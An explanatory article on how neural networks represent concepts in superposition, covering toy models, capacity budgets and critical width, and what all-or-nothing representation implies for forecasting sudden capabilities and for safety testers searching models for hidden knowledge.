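# All-or-nothing representation of concepts in neural networks, and what it implies for sudden capabilities and hidden knowledge

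## What it means for a network to represent a concept

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into a list of numbers. A series of layers then each turn the list they receive into a new one, and the last list gives the answer. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of settings that control these steps, until the answers fit a large set of examples. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To do this well, it has to learn something about places, people, word senses, chemical reactions and many other subjects. The lists of numbers inside it are short compared with everything it could usefully track.

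Theoretical work on small networks suggests that, at least under some conditions, a network that cannot represent every concept well will represent some well and drop others entirely, rather than represent them all with some loss of quality. If large models behave the same way, this could help explain why some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. It could also change how hard it is to find dangerous knowledge inside a model, or to show that the model lacks it.

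### Activations and features

Each slot in a layer's list is a neuron, and the number in that slot for a given input is the neuron's activation. The number of slots is the layer's width, which is in the thousands in large language models. A list of m numbers also specifies a point in m-dimensional space, so researchers treat a layer's state as an arrow (a vector) in that space, which they call the activation space or hidden space.

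A *concept* is something in the world or in text that a model could know about, such as a town or a chemical reaction. A *feature* is the model's internal counterpart of a concept, though researchers often use "feature" for both. In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper largely by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reports that some neurons match a single feature but that this seems rare in large language models.

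They and many others work instead from the *linear representation hypothesis*. On this hypothesis a feature is a direction in the hidden space, and the activation vector for an input is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features the input contains:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here xᵢ is the strength with which feature i is active, which is zero if the concept does not come up, and wᵢ is the feature's *representation vector*. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". It should be possible to tell from the activations that the text concerns tennis, that it names these two players, that the event took place in England and that the win was decisive. Each of these is a term in the sum, and nearly all the other terms are zero.

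The best-known evidence for linear representation is arithmetic on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Later researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read properties of the input from activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned from move sequences in the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99 per cent on the same network. The first probes missed the network's linear representation of the board because they looked for the colour of each stone rather than whose it was.

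Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation means little unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and test data. They also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that all features are directions, from a weak form, which holds that some are. Counterexamples, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle, count against the strong form, while the weak form is hard to refute. Researchers still dispute whether the features they extract from real models are real units, but the theory of all-or-nothing representation assumes the hypothesis.

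### Three dimensions and a fourth feature

A layer of width three is like the corner of a room, where two skirting boards and an upright edge meet at right angles. If one skirting board is the direction for "tennis", the other the direction for "England", and the upright edge the direction for "decisive victory", then any mixture of the three concepts is a single point, and its distance along each edge gives the exact amount of each concept. No fourth direction is at right angles to the other three, so a fourth concept, such as "cats", either gets no vector or gets one that overlaps with at least one of theirs.

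Pointing "cats" straight down, opposite "decisive victory", lets the two concepts share one dimension. A text about cats then produces a point below the floor, which is a negative amount of victory when measured along the upright edge. Networks commonly contain a step, the *ReLU*, that replaces negative numbers with zero, so this error disappears. The arrangement fails only when a text involves both concepts, such as a report of a cat that wins its show by a wide margin. The upward and downward contributions then cancel, and the layer registers neither concept.

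Researchers call this packing of more features than dimensions *superposition*. *Crosstalk*, or interference, is the error that overlapping features cause in one another when they are active together. The benefit of superposition can outweigh this error because of *sparsity*, meaning that any one feature is rarely active. If "cats" and "decisive victory" each come up in one text in a hundred, independently, both appear in only one in ten thousand. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff for an opposed pair of this kind. The gain from representing the extra feature is proportional to its frequency, while the added error is proportional to the square of the frequency. When features are rare and independent, representing only one per dimension is therefore never optimal.

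Sparsity also removes ambiguity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are represented in a plane by directions evenly spaced around a circle. Dark red, made from one third of a unit of red, then lands on the same point as salmon, made from a full unit of red and two thirds of a unit each of green and blue. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point corresponds to only one mixture, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

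Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and spaces of that size contain enormous numbers of directions that are nearly at right angles. Each pair interferes only slightly, but the interference adds up. If the direction along which the next layer reads "happy" leans a little towards the vector for "cat", every text about cats registers as slightly happier than it is, and a text with fifty such features active may have its reading shifted by all fifty. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if a layer holds n features, with at most k active at once, and the next layer reads each one by a linear measurement, a width of order k² log n is enough and not much less will do. The required width only doubles when the number of features is squared, but it roughly quadruples when the number active at once doubles. A layer can therefore hold far more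 features than it has neurons, and the fact that concepts outnumber dimensions does not by itself explain why a network would fail to represent any of them.

### The toy model

Much of the theory rests on one small network, which Elhage and colleagues introduced and later authors adapted. Its input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature, most of them zero. The network compresses x to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then produces an estimate y of the original list:

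h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i is the representation vector wᵢ, so the first line is the same weighted sum as before. The second line uses the transpose, Wᵀ, which swaps the rows and columns of W, to measure how far h extends along each representation vector. The bias b shifts each result by a constant, often slightly downwards so that small amounts of crosstalk fall below zero, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error between y and x, averaged over many inputs. Elhage and colleagues let errors on some features count more than errors on others, while Guo and colleagues weighted all features equally.

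In the toy model, concept i is not represented if column i is all zeros. Then h is the same whether the concept is present or absent, and no later step can recover the difference. The output for that feature is a constant, and the best constant is the feature's average value, so the network does no better than guessing the base rate. The network represents a feature when its column has a length near one. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) adds a measure called *feature capacity*, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much of a dimension such a feature has to itself.

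In their simplest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two dimensions on five features of differing importance. With dense features, the model represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, the model represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

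Guo and colleagues name two broad outcomes. In *partial representation*, some features get vectors of appreciable length and the rest do not. In *full representation*, every feature gets one, but this causes crosstalk. Partial representation always involved superposition in their trained networks, where the represented features outnumbered the dimensions even though other features had vanished. These findings may not apply to large models. A real network has many layers, and a concept missing from one may appear in another. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

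### Four senses of all-or-nothing

The precise claim is that when a network is too narrow for its data, the lengths of its **representation vectors** are *bimodal*, meaning they fall into two clusters, one near zero and one well away from it, with few in between. Differences in frequency or importance cannot fully explain this split, because Guo and colleagues also found it among features that were equally frequent and important. The claim still allows for errors in the represented features, which are subject to crosstalk.

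Researchers use similar language for three other things. One is a **stored fact**. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then prompted them with openings such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". A model either names the right city or does not. Across all the biographies, models below a certain size recalled almost nothing, and models above it recalled most.

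The all-or-nothing unit can also be a **skill acquired during training**. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn in *quanta*, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a model either has or lacks. On an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, the error on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks.

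The last is the success or failure of **a whole training run**. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in training and a group that mostly could not.

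None of these implies the others. A network may have clear vectors for both "Gracie Tessa Howell" and "St. Louis" but lack the link between them, in which case it represents both concepts but not the fact connecting them. Skills may arrive in steps in every training run even if every run reaches the same result. Runs may also cluster into successes and failures with little sudden change as models get larger. Zhao and colleagues found that, above a minimum size, the chance of success rose gradually, even where a single series of models appeared to improve suddenly. Earlier work that Gu and colleagues cite found that the total knowledge stored by a model trained only on biographies is proportional to its size, which is compatible with each fact being either stored or absent.

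### The graded view

On the rival view, models know most things to some degree, and the sharp lines come largely from how researchers measure. The best evidence for this from inside the network comes from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They put the toy model into strong superposition, in which every feature has a vector and the vectors all overlap, and found that error then falls in inverse proportion to width. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and the same relation. This suggests that real models are on the full-representation side, where extra width represents every feature a little more accurately. But by changing *weight decay*, a training setting that normally shrinks weights towards zero, Liu and colleagues could move the toy model between this state and one in which some features drop out. Weight decay, as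 well as width and data, evidently affects whether features are represented.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as a matter of degree. To score a model on the capital of France, the paper pairs correct answers with plausible wrong ones, such as "Paris" with "London", and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This fraction ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model knows the fact perfectly.

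*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, suggests that the middle of such a scale is less important. It tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as known if at least three quarters of the answers were right, weak if at least a quarter were, and unknown otherwise. Between 67 and 93 per cent of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language. When the test was repeated, 98.9 per cent of the unknown labels stayed the same, compared with 59.6 per cent of the weak ones. The middle tier is therefore small, and many of the facts in it probably lie close to a cut-off. The survey deliberately used obscure facts, so results for common knowledge might differ.

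Michaud and colleagues report evidence that fits poorly with the simplest version of their own theory. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the errors on individual tokens did not form two clusters, and predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of one. They propose that most predictions draw on many quanta at once, so that a smooth curve is a sum of small steps. That may well be right, but it makes the all-or-nothing view hard to refute from a model's outputs, since enough small steps will fit any smooth curve. The two views differ more clearly about what happens inside the network. On the graded view, making a layer slightly narrower would make every feature a little noisier, whereas on the all-or-nothing view it would eliminate a few features and leave the rest about as good as they were.

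### Forecasting and safety testing

Developers often use small models to predict what large ones will do. This works if models gain knowledge gradually, because slight competence in a small model can then be an early sign of what larger ones will learn. But if knowledge comes all at once, developers can't tell from a score near zero whether the next larger model will also fail or will recall nearly everything. Gu and colleagues warn that small models tested on a narrow domain may give little or no predictive signal. Zhao and colleagues add that one run at each size is a poor guide, because forecasters need to know both how likely a run is to succeed and how well successful runs perform.

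Safety testers face a related problem when a model gives no useful answer to questions about making a toxin. The knowledge may be *hidden*, meaning that the weights store it but ordinary answers do not show it, or *absent*, meaning that the weights never held it or no longer do. Gekhman and colleagues point out that hidden knowledge is a risk because it may surface unexpectedly. If representation vectors are all-or-nothing, a concept that the model has should leave a vector long enough to find, so a thorough search that finds none is some evidence that the concept is absent. If they are graded, a vector too short to detect might remain, and further training might lengthen it. Even if vectors are all-or-nothing, a clear vector for a nerve agent shows only that the model has the concept, as any model trained on newspapers will. Whether the model could help someone make the agent depends on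 stored facts and skills.

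## Why limited capacity can force an all-or-nothing choice

The idea that a network might keep some features and drop others entirely comes from a very small experiment. Elhage and colleagues reduced their toy model to two features and one hidden dimension, so the hidden layer held a single number. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1 and varied the importance of the other, the "extra" feature, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often both features were active, from always to one input in a hundred. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest error and averaged the rest. Here "all-or-nothing" refers to whether a single feature gets a representation vector of appreciable length, and how much of a dimension is dedicated to that vector.

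### Two features in one dimension

A network can use one number for two features in three natural ways. It can keep only the original feature (W = [1, 0]), keep only the extra one (W = [0, 1]), or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). Which of these the trained networks learned depended on the extra feature's importance and on how often features were active, with sharp borders between the outcomes. When features were active most of the time, the extra feature went directly from not being represented to having the dimension to itself as its importance passed 1. When features were rarer, there was a range of importance in between where the networks stored both features in opposite directions, and this range widened as features became rarer.

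A short calculation shows where such borders come from. Suppose each feature is active with probability p and, when active, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Let I be the importance of the extra feature. If the network drops it and outputs its average instead, the error is its variance multiplied by I:

I(p/3 − p²/4)

If the network stores an opposed pair, it makes errors only when both features are active. It then misses each one by the value of the smaller, which gives an average error of

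(1 + I)p²/6

For two equally important features, these errors are equal when p is 4/7, about 57 per cent. Dropping one feature is better above that frequency, and sharing is better below it. If the extra feature is only a tenth as important as the original, sharing is better only when p is below 16 per cent. Even when the errors are equal, the two arrangements have very different weights. The extra feature's vector has length 0 in one and length 1 in the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, a term from physics for transitions such as the melting of ice, in which one state abruptly replaces another.

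This calculation allows only vectors of length 0 or 1, so it rules out intermediate lengths by assumption. The trained networks are better evidence because their weights could take any value, yet the lengths and overlaps of their vectors still changed sharply.

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with three features in two dimensions. When features are sparse, the extra feature can pass through three states as its importance rises. At first it has no vector, then it shares a dimension with one of the other features, and finally it has a dimension to itself while the other two share one. Both transitions are jumps too. The first changes the feature's length from 0 to about 1, so it determines whether the network represents the concept at all. The second leaves the length about the same and removes the crosstalk.

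### Capacity as a limited budget

Scherlis and colleagues explained these borders by treating the hidden dimensions as a budget that training divides among the features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The dot product wᵢ·wⱼ measures how much two vectors overlap, and it is zero when they are at right angles. The numerator is the squared overlap of the feature's vector with itself, and the denominator is the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. A feature at right angles to all the others therefore has a capacity of 1. Two opposed vectors of equal length have a capacity of 1/2 each, and three vectors evenly spaced around a circle have 2/3 each. A feature with no vector has a capacity of 0 by convention.

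If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between its true value and the value the network reads back along its vector, before any ReLU. A capacity of 0.3 then means the reading accounts for 30 per cent of the feature's variance. Capacity differs from vector length, since a very short vector at right angles to all the others still has a capacity of 1.

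The capacities in a layer of width m can never add up to more than m:

Σᵢ Cᵢ ≤ m

The capacities of all n features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions in the feature vectors. If we list feature i's overlaps with all n features and rescale the list so that its squares add up to 1, Cᵢ is the square of the i-th entry. Each list is a point in n-dimensional space, but all the lists lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because the feature vectors have only m dimensions. Cᵢ is at most the squared length of the projection onto this subspace of the unit vector along the i-th axis. The squared lengths of all n projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

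Trained toy models seem to use nearly all of this budget. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 of them with 1,024 features each and widths from 16 to 512. In every run the capacities added up to approximately the width, falling slightly short when features were very sparse. They have verified this only in toy models.

### When it pays to share

The next step is to ask how much the network's error falls when a feature gets slightly more capacity. This is the marginal return on that feature. Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity never makes the error worse and that some set of weights can produce any division of the budget. If training has found the lowest possible error, there must be a cut-off rate of return that sorts the features into three groups:

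- A dropped feature has a capacity of 0, and even the first small amount of capacity would earn no more than the cut-off.
- A shared feature has a capacity between 0 and 1, and its return at that point equals the cut-off.
- A fully represented feature has a capacity of 1, and the last small amount still earns at least the cut-off.

If extra capacity reduced the error more for one shared feature than for another, moving a little capacity from the second to the first would lower the total error, so the network would not yet be at its minimum. Gu and colleagues later applied similar reasoning about a limited capacity budget to stored facts.

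Whether any features share dimensions depends on how the return on capacity changes as a feature gains more of it. With diminishing returns, the first tenth of a dimension is worth more than the last tenth. Moving capacity to the feature with the higher return lowers that return and raises the other feature's, until the two are equal. Several features can then each hold part of a dimension.

With increasing returns, the same transfer widens the gap, because the more capacity a feature has, the greater the return on giving it more. An even split may give equal returns, but it is then the worst division instead of the best, and extending any small departure from it improves the result. The process stops only when features reach the limits of 0 and 1. Because the budget is a whole number of dimensions, exactly m features end up with one dimension each and the rest get nothing.

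### A model with an exact solution

To find out when each kind of return applies, Scherlis and colleagues built a network simple enough to solve on paper. Elhage and colleagues' network has to reproduce its whole input, but this one computes a single number, a weighted sum of squares:

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ²

The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares its input, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. The features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With the best constant, the average squared error is

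(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from giving features vectors of the wrong length, since a perfect network would give feature i a squared length of vᵢ. The second sum is the loss from crosstalk. The number k is the *kurtosis*, here the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is active with probability p, with strengths spread evenly over a range centered on zero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p). That is 1.8 if the feature is always active and 180 if it is active one time in a hundred. As features become sparser, k rises and the loss from omitting them grows relative to the loss from crosstalk.

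Once the vectors have their best lengths for a given division of capacity, the marginal return on feature i is

2[(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

If k is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ and returns diminish. If k is below 3, it shrinks and returns increase. At exactly 3, the return is the same at every capacity. For k above 3, setting the returns equal gives the optimal capacities:

Cᵢ = clip[((k − 1)/(k − 3))·vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3), 0, 1]

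"Clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. λ is set so that the capacities add up to m, and the cut-off return is 2λ². A feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least λ, nothing if its importance is at most 2λ/(k − 1), and a shared dimension if its importance is in between. When k is 3 or less, the m most important features get one dimension each and no feature shares. The exception is when k is exactly 3 and features tie in importance, which makes every split equally good.

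An example with two features and one dimension shows the difference. Let k be 5, which corresponds to features active 36 per cent of the time. Before clipping, the formula becomes Cᵢ = 2vᵢ/λ − 1. If the importances are 1 and 0.8, the capacities add up to 1 when λ is 1.2, so the features get capacities of 0.67 and 0.33. The return is then 2.88 on both features, so moving capacity between them would not help. Their vectors have squared lengths of 0.8 and 0.4, shorter than the ideal 1 and 0.8. Representing both features less well is the best solution here, because it gives an error of 2.08, compared with 2.56 if the network drops the less important feature and 3.2 if it gives both their ideal lengths.

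If the second importance falls to 0.5, λ becomes 1 and the capacities are 1 and 0. The first small amount of capacity for the weaker feature would yield 2, the same as the last small amount yields for the stronger one. As the weaker feature's importance rises above 0.5, its capacity grows smoothly from 0, without a jump, and is about 0.06 at an importance of 0.55.

When k is 3, which corresponds to features being active 60 per cent of the time, the more important feature instead gets the whole dimension. With importances of 1 and 0.8, the returns are 2 and 1.28 however the dimension is split, so all of it goes to the first feature. The same would happen if the second feature's importance were 0.99. Once that importance passes 1, the second feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 and the first's drops from 1 to 0.

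When k is below 3, a network can also get stuck representing the wrong feature, because training works by small steps. Suppose k is 2, features are active 90 per cent of the time, the importances are again 1 and 0.8, and the less important feature already has the whole dimension. Giving the more important feature a small amount of capacity would reduce the error by only 0.5 per unit, while taking that capacity from the less important feature would increase it by 1.28 per unit. A full swap would cut the error from 1 to 0.64, but a small first step towards it increases the error.

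### Shared dimensions and full-length vectors

Scherlis and colleagues compared their quadratic network with that of Elhage and colleagues, using six features and several kinds of neuron. In both networks, a feature's capacity jumped between 0 and 1 when features were only mildly sparse. When features were sparser, there was also a region in which they shared capacity. In the quadratic network, a feature's capacity rose steadily from 0 to 1 across this region as the feature became more important, whereas in Elhage and colleagues' network it stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of importance. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain shared even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

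Much of this happens because the ReLU removes the negative crosstalk in an opposed pair. The quadratic network squares its overlaps, so an opposed pair has no such advantage, and capacity can be divided in any proportion.

Scherlis and colleagues also proved, more generally, that vectors that use the whole budget always fall into blocks. Vectors overlap only with others in the same block, and the capacities in each block add up to a whole number. The shared features in the quadratic network form one large block, where a feature with less capacity must have a shorter vector. Elhage and colleagues' network tends to form many small blocks, such as pairs of vectors on a line, and changing the lengths of the vectors in one block doesn't affect the capacities in the others.

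This difference matters for the claim that vector lengths are all-or-nothing. In the quadratic network, sharing produces short vectors, which fits the graded view. In the ReLU network, shared features keep vectors of length near 1 but have crosstalk. A feature in the ReLU network can therefore have fractional capacity even though vector lengths there are near 0 or 1.

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and found that the capacities of individual features clustered at a few values. These included 0 for features with no vector, 2/5 for features arranged in pentagons, 1/2 for opposed pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The average number of dimensions per represented feature tended to stay at 1 or 1/2 as sparsity changed.

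These arrangements can make a feature disappear suddenly even when features are sparse. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues placed five equally important features in a plane, each active 5 per cent of the time, and their vectors formed a regular pentagon. When one feature was made rarer, the other vectors moved smoothly towards it, leaving it less space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two opposed pairs, and the fifth feature lost its vector. Both arrangements use the full budget of 2, with five features at 2/5 each or four at 1/2 each. The change is sudden because no good arrangement lies between them. The geometry of shared dimensions, as well as increasing returns, can therefore produce an all-or-nothing outcome.

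### What the argument predicts for language

Strictly increasing returns require features that are active much of the time, and features in language are probably much rarer. Elhage and colleagues point out that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause describing music. If a feature is active on one token in a hundred and its strengths follow the even spread described above, its kurtosis is 180. In the quadratic model, one shared feature could then be almost 90 times as important as another before the less important one dropped out. By this argument, features in language models should share capacity extensively, and a feature should disappear only when it is far less important than others.

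Some language features are much more frequent. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into a sparse sum of features, usually find some that are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these frequent features were by-products of the method. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the part of the activation space that these features occupied in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It found almost no frequent features, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model itself. Some tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others tracked parts of speech or promoted words beginning with a particular letter.

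By the same formula, a feature active on half of all tokens has a kurtosis of 3.6, so two such features could share only if their importances were within a factor of 1.3 of each other. That is close to a strict all-or-nothing choice. But a safety tester checking for knowledge of a particular toxin is looking for a very rare concept, and the quadratic model favours sharing for very rare concepts.

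Rarity can also make a concept more likely to be dropped. In the pentagon experiment, the feature that had become rarer than its neighbours lost its vector. The quadratic model leaves out this effect because it gives every feature the same variance and kurtosis. It also predicts that equally important features will share capacity equally whenever k is above 3, but Guo and colleagues found that equal, sparse features still split into represented and dropped ones in toy models with thousands of features. Increasing returns in the quadratic model cannot explain that result, so the argument that rare concepts are represented in an all-or-nothing way needs a different basis.

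### Where the assumptions may fail

The argument assumes that features are independent, so that any overlap between their vectors is harmful. Words in real text are not independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. "Christmas" often appears with "December", so an overlap between their vectors shifts the reading for "Christmas" in the right direction more often than not. With 200 dimensions, the model placed words with related meanings close together. This clustering weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

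When features are correlated, even short vectors can be enough to recover them. If 10,000 features vary together so regularly that 1,000 numbers determine them all, a layer of width 1,000 can recover every feature exactly. In the solution that Prieto and colleagues describe, the squared lengths of the vectors add up to only 1,000, an average of 0.1 per feature, and the average capacity is also 0.1. With independent features, a capacity of 0.1 would mean recovering a tenth of each feature's variance, but here the overlaps with related features supply the rest. Real text is only approximately this regular, so some error remains for the ReLU to filter. Even so, a short vector is weaker evidence that a model lacks a concept when the model also represents many related ones.

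A network can also lose the distinction between correlated concepts. Elhage and colleagues trained a model on three pairs of features in which the members of each pair were always active together, though at different strengths. When the features were very sparse, all six had separate directions. As they became more frequent, the pairs merged one after another, until the model stored only a combined signal for each pair. A network that merged "thunder" and "lightning" this way would still represent a storm, but not how much thunder or lightning it contained. A search for either concept would still find the combined signal.

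Whether these jumps occur also depends on the network's architecture. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, repeated the phase-diagram experiments with networks divided into "experts", where a small router sends each input to only some of them. Many large language models, including Mixtral and Gemini, use this design. With a single expert, as in an ordinary network, the sharp borders appeared in all three set-ups. With two or three experts, the borders mostly gave way to gradual transitions. This shows that not all neural networks have the jumps, but it is weak evidence about how common they are in large ones. The networks tested had at most three features, and in large models the experts usually replace only part of each layer, while all inputs still pass through a common set of activations.

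Scherlis and colleagues expect their definition of capacity to work for any layer of a deeper network. Applying it requires knowing what the features are, which is easy in a toy model and hard in a language model. The value of a feature in one layer may also depend on what other layers do with it, so a capacity budget for each layer does not give one for the whole model.

The argument also applies to a network at its lowest possible error, which training may not reach. Elhage and colleagues found that training did not easily move a model from one geometric arrangement to another. To get clean results for five features in a plane, they had to train each model several times and keep the best. Developers of large language models can rarely afford to do that. A large model might therefore lack a feature because of how its training happened to go, even though a better solution would have had room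 for it.

The marginal-return argument also leaves out weight decay, which penalises long vectors. With strong weight decay, the toy models of Liu and colleagues represented about as many features as they had dimensions, but with weak or negative weight decay they represented nearly all the features. Negative weight decay pulls every vector towards a length of 1, so in those runs the training method itself favoured full representation.

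## How model width and sparse data decide how many concepts are represented

Guo and colleagues attribute the fact that a network represents some rare, equally important features and drops others to the combined crosstalk of thousands of them. Keeping every feature in a narrow layer makes all of them noisy, so dropping some makes the rest easier to read. "All-or-nothing" here refers to the length of a single feature's representation vector, and the question is how many features get a vector of appreciable length.

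### Two clusters in narrow models, one in wide models

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the toy model on 10,000 features. Each feature was active in one input in 200, so about 50 were active at once. An active feature could take any strength between 0 and 2, with an average of 1. All the features were equally important, and the researchers varied only the model's width.

Every feature started with a random vector of length 1. In narrow models, training shrank some of these vectors almost to zero and left the others with substantial lengths. Lengths were nearly equal within each group, and the biases split into the same two groups. In wide models, all 10,000 vectors had nearly the same length. The *critical width*, m*, is the smallest width at which the two groups become one.

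Too little training can produce misleading results in models like these, because a rare feature appears in few training examples. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where each feature should get its own dimension. When features were active only one time in a hundred, about 82 per cent of them still appeared to share dimensions, because training had stopped too early. Undertraining is unlikely to explain the vanished vectors, because Guo and colleagues got the same results when they extended training from 30,000 to 50,000 steps, and a feature that had hardly been trained would have kept its starting length of 1 instead of vanishing.

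### Why the network does not shorten every vector

In the toy model, giving all features slightly worse vectors doesn't help a narrow network, although the graded view might lead one to expect networks to do this. If a feature's vector has length s, the feature's own contribution to the reading is proportional to s², while the crosstalk from other features is proportional to s. Halving the length of one vector therefore cuts its signal to a quarter but its crosstalk only to a half.

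Shortening all the vectors together reduces signal and crosstalk in the same proportion, so the readings are no clearer. But dropping half of the features roughly halves the variance of the crosstalk on the rest. Training can therefore favor keeping some features and dropping others, even when the features are identical.

### The cost of dropping a feature and the cost of keeping it

Let n be the number of features, m the width and Ē the average number of features active at once. Each feature is then active with probability p = Ē/n. If the network drops a feature, it misses that feature's full strength whenever the feature is active. The average squared strength is 4/3, so the error is about

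(4/3)p

This cost does not depend on the width. In the main experiment it is about 0.0067 per feature.

The drawback of keeping a feature is crosstalk. When many more than m vectors are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. With Ē features active, the crosstalk on any one reading has a variance of about (4/3)Ē/m.

Most features are inactive on any given input, and their readings should be zero. The bias that best suppresses their crosstalk is a downward shift of about √(2 ln(n/Ē)) standard deviations, or 3.3 in this experiment. This shift grows with n/Ē because having more inactive features per active one creates more crosstalk to suppress.

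The same shift also lowers the readings of active features. The network compensates by making its vectors slightly longer, but no single length is right for both weak and strong activations. With these strengths, a quarter of the squared shift remains as error. Multiplying by p, the chance that the feature is active, gives the cost per feature when the network keeps them all:

(2/3)p · (Ē/m) · ln(n/Ē)

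This cost shrinks as the layer gets wider.

### The critical width

Now suppose the network keeps only a fraction f of the features. Each feature it keeps receives crosstalk from only a fraction f of the others, so the total cost of crosstalk is proportional to f². The average error per feature is

f² · (2/3)p · (Ē/m) · ln(n/Ē) + (1 − f) · (4/3)p

The first term is the cost of the kept features and the second is the cost of the dropped ones. The sum is smallest when

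f = m / (Ē ln(n/Ē))

as long as this is below 1. The network keeps every feature once m reaches

m* = Ē ln(n/Ē)

For 10,000 features with 50 active at once, this is 50 × ln 200, or about 265. Guo and colleagues write the general result as m* ~ Ē log(n/Ē), with a constant factor that depends on how much the strengths vary and is 1 for the strengths in this experiment.

At half this width, about 132, a network that keeps all its features has the same loss per feature as it would from dropping them. But each extra feature also adds crosstalk to the readings of all the others, and this further loss doubles the width needed to represent every feature.

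The derivation assumes that crosstalk is weak, which is not really true near the transition. At a width of 265, its standard deviation would be about 0.5, half the average strength of an active feature. Guo and colleagues treat their trained models as fully represented from a width of 350, so the estimate is about right but may be somewhat low. The formula also predicts that the critical width rises as strengths become more varied, but in the experiments it fell. A numerical version of the theory correctly predicts this fall. The simple formula is therefore a better guide to how the critical width grows with Ē and n than to its exact value.

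The critical width depends far more on how many features are active together than on how many exist. With 10,000 features and 50 active at once, it is 265. Doubling the number active to 100 raises it to about 460, while increasing the total number of features to a million raises it only to about 495.

The error behaves differently on the two sides of the transition. Well below m*, most features are missing and the error is about (4/3)Ē/n. It is proportional to the number of active features, and extra width reduces it only slowly. Well above m*, the error is about

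(2/3) · Ē²/(nm) · ln(n/Ē)

Here, doubling the width halves the error, and doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it. At a width of 1,000, the error in the main experiment should be about 0.0009 per feature, less than a seventh of the error from dropping every feature.

### A gradual total made of separate losses

The fraction of features represented rises continuously with width until it reaches 1. Physicists call this a continuous phase transition, unlike the jump in the two-feature experiment. The formula gives a straight line, with about 38 per cent of features represented at width 100 and about 75 per cent at width 200. The trained models did not follow this line exactly, since the number of features per dimension peaked near the transition, but there was no width at which most of the features suddenly appeared.

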